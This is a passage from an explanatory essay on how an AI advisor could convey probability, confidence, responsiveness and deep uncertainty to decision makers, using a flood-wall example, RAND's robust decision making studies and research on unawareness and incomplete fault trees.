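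The National Intelligence University would object to that briefing. Its note gives an invented example in which analysts judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgement, and calls the combination nonsensical. Whether it is depends on what confidence means. If low confidence means a wide range of opinion, the note is nearly right. For the plausible figures to average 97%, no more than 6% of the weight can fall on figures of 50% or less, which leaves little room for doubt. If low confidence means thin evidence about the case, the combination makes sense. A doctor can be almost sure that a patient doesn't have a rare disease without running a single test, because so few people have it. Hayden's certainty was apparently of this sort.

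Responsiveness also counted in favour of waiting. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and the agencies still had ways to learn more about it. In the Abbottabad case, by contrast, they had run out of useful ways to collect evidence by the spring of 2011, and each week of delay gave the occupants another chance to leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that the analysts had better evidence and closer agreement about al-Kibar than about Abbottabad, and yet Abbottabad was the site the United States raided. (Israel bombed the Syrian reactor later in 2007.)

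It is hard to say how much the phrase "low confidence" influenced Bush's decision. A threat that is years away isn't imminent, however good the evidence for it. If Hayden had left out the confidence level and reported only what the agencies had found, what they had looked for and not found, and how long the reactor needed, the president could have reached the same decision for clearer reasons.

### What officials and novices did with the three meanings

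To find out whether decision makers respond to these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College in August 2016. Most were US military officers, and about a third were civilians. Each read three scenarios: a raid to free hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and travel restrictions in response to a reported plot. The researchers randomly assigned four details in each scenario. The probability of success was one of two values 15 points apart, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. The scenario also described the evidence as plentiful or scarce, the disagreement among analysts as minimal or significant, and the estimate as likely or unlikely to change substantially with further study.

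The officials then rated four statements on a seven-point scale. Probability, disagreement and responsiveness each had a statistically significant effect on whether they supported the action, while the effect of reliability just missed significance (p = 0.06). Reliability most affected whether officials thought the action would be hard to defend in public, much as the theory predicts. Responsiveness affected their wish to gather more information at least twice as strongly as it affected any other answer.

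The average support for gathering more information was as follows:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When the analysts mostly agreed, officials who read that the estimate could change were 0.88 points more in favor of waiting (p < 0.001). That is about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect for one clause in a short text. When the analysts disagreed, the same clause added only 0.31 points, which could be chance (p = 0.10). Similarly, disagreement added 0.70 points when officials read that the estimate was unlikely to change, but only 0.12 when they read that it could change.

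Friedman and Zeckhauser think officials are following a sensible two-step rule, in which they first ask whether waiting would teach them anything and, if it wouldn't, still hesitate while the analysts disagree. The second step is questionable, because if further study won't move the estimate, it won't resolve the disagreement either, and waiting only delays the decision. Even in the lowest cell of the table, the average was above the midpoint of the scale, so officials leaned towards collecting information that the analysts had told them would change little. Perhaps they didn't believe the analysts. Some councils will probably order more study even when an AI advisor reports that it won't help.

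The second experiment tested whether people without training could produce the labels. Through an online platform, 1,000 Americans each gave probabilities for ten political events, such as Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 election or Congress passing gun control. They also used five-point scales to rate whether they could defend each estimate with reliable information, whether reasonable people could differ about it and whether further study could change their answer.

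Respondents gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings were at least three points apart. The correlations between the ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.53. Random answers would also produce differences, so Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether each rating varied systematically by question after controlling for the probability and the other two ratings. Of these question effects, 65% were significant at the 5% level. On Clinton's chances, for example, people claimed unusually good evidence and thought their view unusually unlikely to change, but also thought that others could reasonably disagree.

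So untrained people can tell the three ideas apart. But the study didn't check whether the estimates they called stable later changed, so we don't know whether their ratings were correct. It also didn't involve an AI. An advisor whose labels would guide a decision about a wall needs ratings that are accurate as well as consistent.

### When to wait for a study

Responsiveness affects what the council should do more directly than the other two meanings, and we can calculate its effect in the flood wall example. Costs are again in millions of dollars. The estimate is 25%, so without further information the city builds the wall and pays 40. Now suppose the city could first commission a study for 5.

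If the study is equally likely to move the estimate to 5% or to 45%, the council should wait. At 5% it wouldn't build, and its expected loss would be 5% × 200 = 10. At 45% it would build for 40. The average is 25, or 30 including the price of the study, which is 10 less than building now. If the study would leave the estimate at 25%, the council would build anyway and would have spent 45 in total.

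| The study would move the estimate to | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of building now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 45% | 30 | 40 | Wait |
| 15% or 35% | 40 | 40 | No difference |
| 21% or 29% | 45 | 40 | Build now |
| 25% (no movement) | 45 | 40 | Build now |

The reported probability is 25% in every row, but the right action changes from waiting to building. This is the clearest case of a council needing more than the probability. In the third row, the estimate moves but stays above 20%, so the study is wasted.

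The two possible results in each row must average 25%, because an advisor that expected a study to raise its estimate on balance should already have raised it. Responsiveness therefore describes how widely the later estimates might vary and can't include an expected rise or fall.

A phrase such as "this estimate could change substantially", which the officials at the War College read, isn't enough for the calculation. Suppose a study has a one in ten chance of proving that a flood is impossible, and will otherwise raise the estimate to about 28%. The phrase would be accurate, but the city would still build in nine cases out of ten. The expected cost of waiting is 0.9 × 40 + 5 = 41, so the city should build now for 40.

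The figures also assume that no flood comes while the council waits. If a wall begun today would protect the town during that time, a roughly 5% chance of a flood before the study is finished would cancel the saving in the first row, since 5% of 200 is 10. An advisor that recommends a study in February should therefore consider the risk of a flood when the snow melts.

Responsiveness depends on what the decision maker can afford, as Friedman and Zeckhauser emphasise, and this sets it apart from the other two meanings. The advisor has to say which study it has in mind, what the study would cost and how long it would take. It might write: "A survey of old flood marks would take four months and cost $5 million. I think it is equally likely to lower the estimate to about 5% or raise it to about 45%."

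An AI could use simulation to estimate how far a survey of flood marks might move its estimate. It would generate a plausible set of flood marks from one of its river models, then update its estimate as if the survey had found them. It would repeat this a few thousand times, choosing each model in proportion to its confidence in that model, and record the results. A human analyst would rarely have time for that. However, the simulated surveys contain only surprises that the models allow for. A real survey might find that the river once ran through a different valley, in which case the spread of simulated results would be too narrow.

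### A current threat and an expected change

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), treats the present situation separately from how it is likely to change. In November 2026, Anthropic shared mathematical results that one of its AI models had found about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that should resist future quantum computers. US standards already rely on these methods. The main result was a new quantum attack on some of the underlying mathematical problems. CIRG published its assessment two weeks later.

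The panel found that the new attack would need vastly more computation to break the US standards than older attacks, which were already far out of reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the new attack to break the weakest versions. The panel thought it was reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but said it was an open question whether they would make the standards any easier to break.

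The present threat is negligible, and a much smaller quantum computer would break the older systems, so the panel recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards. Because the attack may improve, it also recommended the highest security level each application can support, combinations of methods with different mathematical foundations, and designs that let engineers replace one method quickly. A single rating, such as "moderate confidence that the standards are secure", would have supported neither set of recommendations.

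The panel could predict which way its estimate would move, which the flood advisor can't, because it was estimating how much computation the best known attack needs. Once somebody has published an attack, that figure can only stay the same or fall. The panel couldn't have predicted a direction for the probability that the standards will be broken within ten years, because that probability should already include the improvements it expects. The panel didn't give such a probability, or say how large an improvement it expected or by when, so a bank couldn't repeat the flood wall calculation with its own costs. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, did give a timescale, of weeks or months, for experts to work out the consequences. He advised organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce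 mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

Soon afterwards, on December 3, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced that it "remains confident in the security" of its standards, but gave none of this detail. It also urged organisations to move to the standards faster, because unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet now. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), whose models these were, confirmed the findings two days later and said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results. Someone who had heard only that AI was finding holes in encryption, and that experts expected worse, might well have delayed the switch to lattice methods and kept using the systems that officials wanted them to leave.

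## When probabilities cannot be agreed

Suppose the city lies near the river's mouth, so its wall would also have to hold back the sea over the next eighty years. The advisor could estimate this spring's flood risk from how often the river flooded in similar springs. The risk late in the century depends on how fast ice sheets melt and how much carbon dioxide people emit, and the city's experts use models that give very different answers. The advisor can average those answers, but experts who trust only their own model won't accept the result.

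Planners call this situation deep uncertainty. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the IPCC uses the term when experts or stakeholders don't know, or can't agree on, one or more of the following:

- which models describe how the system works
- how probable the different values of the important variables are
- how to value the possible outcomes

Whether uncertainty is deep therefore depends on the people involved as well as on the evidence. An advisor may have a firm estimate, but if half the council rejects the sea-level model behind it, the estimate won't settle the council's argument.

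### Starting from the plan

Analysts usually predict the future first and then recommend the best plan for it. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), this works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise people may argue about projections instead of solutions, or choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. Robust decision making (RDM), which Lempert and others developed at the research organisation RAND, reverses the order. Analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it would fail:

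1. The parties frame the decision. They list the options they control (levers), the factors they don't control (uncertainties) and the measures of success, and analysts build a model that connects them. For the city, the levers are different walls, the uncertainties include sea level and building costs, and the measure is total cost.
2. Analysts run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one set of assumptions, such as a 60 cm rise in sea level with high building costs.
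3. They work out how badly each option does in each future, often as regret.
4. They look for the conditions that separate the futures in which an option fails from the rest.
5. The parties compare what they would gain and give up with each option.
6. They revise the options to deal with the weaknesses they have found, and the analysts run the model again.

Regret here is how much more an option costs than the cheapest option in the same future, so calculating it requires no probabilities. The table below reduces the city's decision to three futures. Costs are in millions of dollars and include flood damage, with regrets in brackets. The expandable wall is a low wall with foundations strong enough for the city to raise it later.

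| Option | Low sea level | Medium | High | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 80 (40) | 200 (140) | 140 |
| Full wall | 40 (40) | 40 (0) | 60 (0) | 40 |
| Expandable wall | 15 (15) | 50 (10) | 65 (5) | 15 |

In each of the three futures, the expandable wall costs at most 15 more than the cheapest option, but it is never the cheapest itself. An advisor that recommended the cheapest option for the most likely future would therefore never recommend the expandable wall.

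A council that had probabilities might well choose the same wall. The expandable wall has the lowest expected cost if the low future has any probability from 30% to 65%, however councillors divide the rest between the medium and high futures. Two councillors who give the low future 30% and 65% can therefore vote for the same wall without settling their disagreement. A councillor could have reason to prefer the full wall only if they put the low future's probability below about 29%, or to do nothing only if they put it above about 67%.

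### Finding the conditions for failure

A table of a thousand futures is too long to read, so *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) proposed using statistics to find the few that matter. The technique is now known as scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) explains that a scenario here is a set of futures in which a plan fails to meet its goals. A typical algorithm starts with all the simulated futures and repeatedly trims away groups with few failures, until most of the remaining futures are failures and a few simple conditions describe them.

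Two figures show how good such a description is. Coverage is the share of all the failures that fall inside the region. Density is the share of futures inside the region that are failures. Suppose the advisor simulates 1,000 futures for the expandable wall and counts it as failing if it costs more than $70 million, which happens in 200 of them. It could describe those failures in two ways:

| Conditions | Futures in the region | Failures in the region | Coverage | Density |
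|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sea rises more than 80 cm | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| The sea rises more than 80 cm, and raising the wall takes over ten years | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |

The single condition covers nearly every failure, but the wall doesn't fail in more than half of the futures that meet it. Adding the second condition makes the warning more specific but misses 50 failures. The advisor could then report that the expandable wall usually fails if the sea rises by more than 80 cm and raising the wall takes over ten years. Even without knowing how likely this is, the council can see that buying the land and obtaining the permits now would reduce the time needed to raise the wall.

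### Water plans and terrorism insurance

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to an area of Southern California that had about 800,000 people in the mid-2000s. In 2005 it planned to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use more than sixfold, without considering climate change. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan in 200 futures. They counted it as failing if it cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, including the cost of shortages. That limit was 20% above the expected cost if all the agency's assumptions held. The plan failed in about 120 of the futures.

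Scenario discovery identified three conditions that caused trouble in combination: rainfall declined by at least 10%, the share of rain soaking into the ground dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Lempert and colleagues conclude that the plan should do reasonably well unless all three occur together.

That conclusion is too reassuring. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert 2008) says the three factors explain 70% of the high-cost cases. If this means that 70% of the plan's 120 failures met all three conditions, the other 36 did not. At least 84 of the 200 futures then met the conditions, so at most 116 didn't, and the plan failed in at least 31% of those. An advisor that reports the conditions for failure should therefore also report how many failures fall outside them.

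The researchers then let the plan change over time. If the agency checked its supplies every five years and took further action when they fell too low, the number of failures dropped from about 120 to 30. According to Lempert and colleagues, the agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water early, which left 25 failures. Doing everything at once would have removed almost all the failures, but might have used up staff time and political goodwill. The agency was also lucky that many local sources were likely to become cheaper than imported water. A more robust plan could therefore save it money, whereas a flood wall that turns out not to be needed only adds expense.

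RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows how much can depend on a single assumption. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: how likely an attack with losses above $40 billion was, and how much Congress would compensate the uninsured. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the law saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed the law. The analysis was not the only reason, but it showed members that their disagreement was about how much Congress would compensate uninsured owners.

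A much larger application is under way on the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026). The bureau, which runs the federal dams on the river, found no scientific consensus on the probabilities of future flows. In *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), it therefore judges each plan by how well the plan meets its goals over a broad range of flows and by which flows are likely to make it fail. For the final study, modellers simulated each plan with 400 sequences of river flow, as Callihan (2026) describes in *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*.

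### Whether people choose better this way

RAND held four workshops with the Inland Empire agency's managers, local politicians and residents, which Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) describe in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers*. The first three compared traditional scenarios, probability forecasts and RDM. Lempert's slides give these typical answers for two of the methods:

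| Statement | Traditional scenarios | RDM with scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

Participants therefore found the RDM results more useful but much harder to explain. That is a serious drawback for a council, which has to justify a wall to taxpayers who did not attend the workshops.

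After the fourth workshop, which presented adaptive plans, 75% of participants thought more highly of the planners' ability to manage the effects of climate change, and 35% thought bad climate change would have more serious consequences than they had believed. About 40% now thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, which is awkward for a method that avoids probabilities. They may have learned something about the climate, but they may also have treated the share of simulated futures in which the plan failed as a probability. The workshops had no control group, and the researchers were evaluating their own method.

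*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports a more controlled test. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a great deal of uncertainty. They all used software that let them explore many strategies, but some saw scenarios and others saw forecasts. The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainty, largely because it paid more attention to the worst futures.

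So the format can change what people choose from the same options. Whether they choose better depends on whether robustness is the right aim, since a council that always plans for the worst case will build too many walls.

There is little other evidence. Phadnis and colleagues (2017) reviewed the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students as participants. Two tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios reduced the influence of a problem's wording, and participants rated their own decisions as better. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, wrote that RDM's effectiveness still needed wider evaluation.

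### Adaptive pathways and info-gap theory

Planners who use adaptive pathways draw a map of possible actions and mark the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. They also choose signs to watch, so they can switch in time. Suppose the low wall protects the city until the sea has risen 60 cm, and raising the wall takes ten years. The council must start work by the time the rise reaches 50 cm if the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, or 40 cm if it is rising by 2 cm a year.

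Flood managers in New Zealand have used this method, and the Dutch government has used it for floods and water supply. It overlaps with RDM, which can identify the conditions that a pathway needs to avoid. An AI advisor could check the tide gauge every day and warn the council when a decision is due. The plan still depends on future councils to expand the wall when needed.

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a plan stops meeting its requirement. Suppose the council wants an expected cost of no more than 60, and the advisor's best estimate is a 25% chance of a flood this spring. Without a wall, the expected cost reaches 60 at a probability of 30%, so the estimate can be 5 points too low. The temporary barriers cost 18 and halve the damage. With them, the expected cost reaches 60 at 42%, so the estimate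 can be 17 points too low. The full wall keeps the expected cost within the limit whatever the probability is.

This method is simple to compute and explain, and it suits a council that has a reasonable estimate and wants to know how much to depend on it. Critics object that the method searches outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong. That objection is strong under deep uncertainty, because the parties may not accept any starting estimate. Analysts using robust decision making (RDM) cover the whole range of futures from the beginning, but they have to decide how wide that range should be.

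### The probabilities behind the list of futures

Choosing the range brings probabilities back in. Suppose the advisor adds an extreme future to the city's table, in which doing nothing costs 400, the full wall 120 and the expandable wall 190. The expandable wall's largest regret rises from 15 to 70, while the full wall's stays at 40. The full wall now looks like the more robust choice. Anyone who leaves out the extreme future has in effect judged it too unlikely to matter, without writing that judgement down. (Futures that nobody has thought of are a separate problem.)

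Failure counts can mislead in a similar way. The Inland Empire plan failed in about 60% of the simulated futures, but that doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failing. The researchers ran this test only on futures with declining rainfall, although the climate projections also allowed for an increase of about 10%. The plan performed well in wetter climates, so including those futures would have lowered the failure rate.

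The Colorado River analysis has drawn praise and this kind of criticism. Audubon (2026), in a joint comment with other conservation groups, praised the draft for moving beyond the assumption that the river will soon recover. But some experts and water managers told Aspen Journalism (*Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*, 2026) that the flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity caused by climate change. Simulating 400 sequences doesn't resolve that objection for people who think all of them are too wet.

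Defenders of RDM can fairly reply, at least when the advisor reports conditions instead of counts, that the findings don't depend on how many simulated futures meet each condition. "The wall fails if the sea rises by more than 80 cm" remains true whether ten or five hundred of the futures include such a rise. The advisor can also widen the range of simulated futures until every option fails, and report where each one does. The council must then judge whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. This still requires a judgement about probability, but it is much easier than agreeing on a full set of probabilities for sea level in 2100.

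Regret has its own weakness, because it depends on which options are listed. Suppose the national government offers to help move the waterfront district. The city would pay 70 but get 50 back in the high future, so relocation would cost 70, 70 and 20 in the three original futures. The cheapest option in the high future now costs 20 instead of 60. This raises the expandable wall's largest regret to 45, while the full wall's is still 40. Relocation has a largest regret of 70, so the council would reject it, but the offer has still changed the choice from the expandable wall to the full wall, although neither wall's cost has changed.

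Analysts can avoid this by using a fixed limit, as in the Inland Empire study. If the council can afford at most 70, both walls pass in all three futures and doing nothing fails in two, whatever other options are on the list. A limit of 62 would rule out the expandable wall. The council should choose the limit, because it depends on how much the city can bear to lose. The advisor can help by giving the council the whole table of costs along with any ranking based on regret.

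### Whether the advisor should keep its probabilities to itself

The most important objection for an AI advisor is that a list of failure conditions can hide what the advisor believes. If the advisor thinks the high future has only a 2% chance, the council would surely want to know. Describing that future in detail without giving the estimate may frighten the council into building.

Some scientists pressed the IPCC to assign probabilities to the emissions scenarios it published in 2000, or at least to name a most likely one. The IPCC refused because it thought such figures would mislead. Technology and society are hard to predict, and they also respond to what people expect of them. A forecast of high emissions, for example, might persuade governments to cut them.

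That argument is stronger for emissions than for ice sheets, because ice sheets don't react to forecasts. Leaving out probabilities also doesn't stop readers from supplying their own, as the participants in the Inland Empire workshop may have done. Similarly, officials at Grand Forks withheld their uncertainty, and residents drew their own conclusions.

The terrorism insurance study suggests a compromise. The analysts used a risk-modelling company's estimate of the likelihood of large attacks as a reference point, and showed how far the true likelihood could differ from it before the law stopped saving money. A flood advisor could do the same: "The expandable wall usually fails if the sea rises by more than 80 cm and raising the wall takes over ten years. I put the chance of both at about 10%. The university's model implies 30%." Councillors who distrust the 10% can ignore it and still use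 the first sentence.

If the advisor has no basis for a figure, it should say so. It shouldn't cite "deep uncertainty" to avoid a question it could answer. The advisor can still have an estimate when councillors disagree, and some of them may be wrong.

### Disagreement about values

The definition of deep uncertainty also covers disagreement about which outcomes are good, and evidence about the sea can't resolve that. Suppose only the full wall would cut off the old harbour from the sea. In the medium future, the full wall costs 40 and the expandable wall 50. Half the councillors don't care about the harbour, so for them the full wall is cheaper by 10. The others value the harbour at 40, so for them the full wall effectively costs 80, 30 more than the expandable one.

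An advisor that averaged these values would value the harbour at $20 million and report that the expandable wall was $10 million cheaper. No councillor holds that view, and the report would omit that half of them prefer the full wall. The advisor could instead report that, in the medium future, the expandable wall is better for anyone who values the harbour at more than $10 million. Each councillor could compare that figure with their own valuation and see that they disagree about the harbour's value. The councillors should then combine their views by voting.

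Since 2001 the IPCC has presented some risks in a similar way. Its "burning embers" diagrams use bars that change from cool to hot colours as the planet warms. Separate bars cover threatened natural systems, extreme weather, the distribution of harm, the total effect on the world and large one-off events. Someone who worries most about coral reefs and someone who worries most about the world economy can read different bars. Because the diagrams show the risk at each level of warming, readers can use them without agreeing on how much warming will happen.

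People with different beliefs can sometimes still agree on what to do. Lempert and colleagues report that the Inland Empire agency built support for its plan even among people who doubted climate change. Agreement has been harder to reach on the Colorado River, where seven states have to share a shrinking supply and an analysis of which plans are robust doesn't settle who should give up water. In August 2026 the federal government finalised its plan without a deal among the states (Winslow, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*, 2026). The decision leaves room for later changes by setting a broad framework for ten years but operating guidelines for only the first two (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026).

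### Language models and the role of experts

This kind of planning takes a lot of work, partly because analysts have to turn what people say about a problem into a computer model. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) propose having a language model write the first draft of the computer model. People describe the problem in ordinary words, and the language model identifies the options, goals and uncertainties. It then suggests other perspectives, combines everything into one model and writes a simulation in Python. People check and correct its work at each stage, and planners can then run the simulation with existing software for exploring many possible futures.

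Pei and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems: how much pollution a town should release into a lake, and how a wind-power company should bid in an electricity market. Both times, the program worked correctly after a few rounds of corrections. They had found much the same with ChatGPT-5 in *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (2025), where other common models did slightly worse.

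The lake problem is a standard test, and the language models may have seen its published code in training. The electricity problem is the better test for that reason, and because earlier researchers had modelled it in different ways. Neither test involved a real dispute, so the results don't show whether opponents of a wall would accept an AI's description of the problem.

Pei and colleagues recommend using language models as planning aids instead of leaving the planning to them, because the models can be unreliable over long chains of reasoning. Better models will weaken that reason, but the council would still have reason not to hand over the planning, because whoever frames the problem decides which futures to simulate and which results to measure. If the advisor frames it, its assumptions about what is likely or important can enter the analysis before the council sees any results. To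 guard against this, the council can ask which uncertainties the advisor included and which it left out. It can also ask the wall's opponents to add futures of their own, since an AI can easily rerun the whole analysis.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that experts who rely on predictions in a fast-changing world can undermine trust and make good decisions harder. He wants them to use several models, keep learning and develop solutions with the people affected. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he asks experts to stop concentrating on what will happen and to help find policies that produce good outcomes "no matter what the future brings".

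That is good advice for a wall that must last eighty years, but it is less useful for this spring's flood, where a calibrated 25% probability gives the council most of the information it needs. It also overstates what the method can do. The plan that the Inland Empire agency chose still failed in 25 of the 200 futures, and an expert who recommends such a plan should be able to say which futures those are.

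## Possibilities nobody has listed

A stress test can contain many futures, but they all combine factors that somebody has listed. Suppose the people who built the city's two river models never thought about the old dam upstream. The models give flood probabilities of 15% and 35%, so the advisor reports 25% and a range of 15–35%. The range would be the same whether the dam was sound or about to collapse.

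Suppose an engineer inspects the dam and finds an 8% chance that it will fail and flood the town, whether or not the river floods. In the first model, the town has an 85% chance of escaping a river flood and a 92% chance of escaping a dam failure, so its chance of escaping both is about 78%, and the probability of a flood rises from 15% to 22%. In the second model, it rises from 35% to 40%. The range moves up but doesn't get wider. If the wall would also hold back water from the dam, this could settle the decision, because 15% was below the break-even probability of 20% and both new figures are above it.

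*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) argues that the same limit applies to every calculated range. Whatever a model leaves out doesn't widen its error bars. Fauriat's examples include the risk models that banks used before the 2008 financial crisis, which left out the scenario of mortgages in many regions failing together, rather than giving a wide range for its probability. The essay presents no new data, and Fauriat discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote the prose, but the argument holds because a calculation can vary only the quantities in it.

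Fauriat concludes that no formal method can close this gap, because any procedure for checking a list depends on another list of things to check. That is true if closing the gap means naming the missing possibilities, Rumsfeld's "unknown unknowns". But just as Knight's insurer needn't know which buildings will burn, an advisor may be able to estimate how often its lists turn out to be incomplete without knowing what they lack.

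### Knowing that something is missing

Economists study unawareness partly because it affects contracts. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who arranges to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway they want. The homeowner doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and doesn't know that they don't know, because the question has never occurred to them.

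Standard models of knowledge start from a set of possible states of the world. A person knows something if it is true in every state they consider possible. Dekel and colleagues asked whether such a model could contain someone who is truly unaware of a possibility, and set three conditions:

- If you are unaware of a possibility, you don't know that it is true, and you don't know that you don't know.
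- You never know that you are unaware of that particular possibility.
- If you are unaware of a possibility, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

They proved that under these conditions nobody in the model can be unaware of anything, as long as people know whatever is true in every state. Suppose the homeowner is unaware of the regulation. By the third condition, they are unaware of being unaware of it. By the first condition, applied to that unawareness, they don't know that they don't know they are unaware. But the second condition holds in every state, so they do know that they don't know they are unaware. This contradiction means the homeowner can't have been unaware of the regulation.

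The underlying problem is that people in such a model must understand the whole set of states, including the ones they have supposedly never thought of. An advisor that calculates from a list of states, as Savage's theory requires, can't find out what is missing from the list by calculating more carefully. Dekel and colleagues do think that a person can know they are unaware of something, though not what it is. An advisor can therefore report without contradiction that its list may be incomplete.

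Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, dispute how much the theorem proves. The theorem imposes the three conditions on every state, including states included only to describe what somebody considers possible. If the conditions apply only to states that represent real situations, a standard model with just three states can include unawareness. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it doesn't help an advisor find a missing cause.

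Their distinction between kinds of awareness is more useful in practice. In a Sherlock Holmes story, a police inspector fails to notice that a dog did nothing in the night, though he could easily have thought about it. Someone who has never encountered the idea of a computer, by contrast, can't think about computer prices at all. An AI trained on much of what people have written will probably make the inspector's kind of mistake more often. It knows what dams are and would discuss this one if somebody asked. The council can therefore benefit from asking for the list of causes several times, from different starting points, such as "The town has flooded and the river was low. What happened?"

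The best remedy for the remaining gaps is to ask other people. Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, argues that only someone else can point out our current unknown unknowns, and recommends consulting people whose knowledge differs from our own. A maintenance worker or an insurer's claims department would be a better choice than a second copy of the same AI, which probably overlooks the same things.

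Smithson also agrees with a reader who suggested that many surprises come from unforeseen connections between things people already know about. Two drugs may each be safe alone but harmful together. An AI can search for such connections more persistently than people. A list of 20 known causes of flooding contains 190 pairs, and an AI could consider all of them in a few minutes.

### When the list grows

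In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) developed a theory of how an advisor's beliefs should change when someone points out a cause it had missed. Under their rule, the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the advisor attributes 60% of the risk of flooding to melting snow and 40% to heavy rain. If it then learns about ice jams and gives them 20%, melting snow drops to 48% and heavy rain to 32%, which keeps the ratio of three to two.

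Steele and Stefánsson, who examine this sort of conservative change in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, are among the philosophers who reject the rule as a general requirement. Suppose the advisor based its original figures on 50 past floods, attributing 30 to snow and 20 to rain. Ice jams happen in cold springs, so they may have caused 10 of the "snow" floods. If so, the shares should be 40% for snow, 40% for rain and 20% for ice. Rain keeps its share, but the old ratio of snow to rain no longer holds. An advisor that adds a cause to its list should therefore review the other entries too, and tell the council which of them have changed.

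People can also expect their list of possibilities to grow without knowing what will be added. Someone who pays to postpone a decision when every plan they can think of is already available seems to expect to think of another. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to such cases. In the extended theory, a decision maker has a belief about how likely they are to discover unknown consequences, and assigns a value to consequences that they can't describe and may not exist.

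Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people apparently learn which situations are more likely to surprise them. An engineer expects more surprises from a new floodgate design than from a type of earth bank that towns have used for a century, even if she can't say what the surprises will be. If an advisor can learn to make the same distinction, it can report which options are more likely to bring surprises.

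### How people read an incomplete list

People are bad at noticing what is missing from a list of causes. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes. Their tree for a car that won't start had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch, and on average gave "all other problems" about 8%.

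Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. The second group gave most of the missing share to the remaining branches. Professional mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

Later studies, including one of managers in the hospitality industry, found the effect again, but researchers disagreed about the reason. People may forget causes they can't see. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people may also stretch the remaining categories, for example by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. That would be a reasonable way to read a vague diagram, and it would account for part of the result.

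Either way, a council that sees a neat list from its advisor is in the position of the second group. If the list omits the dam, few councillors will notice, and a longer and better-written list may make them even less likely to look for omissions. The AI could make the same mistake when it judges its own list, since it learned from text that people wrote. An auditor can easily check this by repeating the experiment on the AI. The auditor would ask it for probabilities on a full list of causes, remove several entries, and give the shorter list to a fresh copy. If the removed entries totaled 30%, the fresh copy's probability for "something else" should be about 30 points higher than the original's.

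### A probability for "something else"

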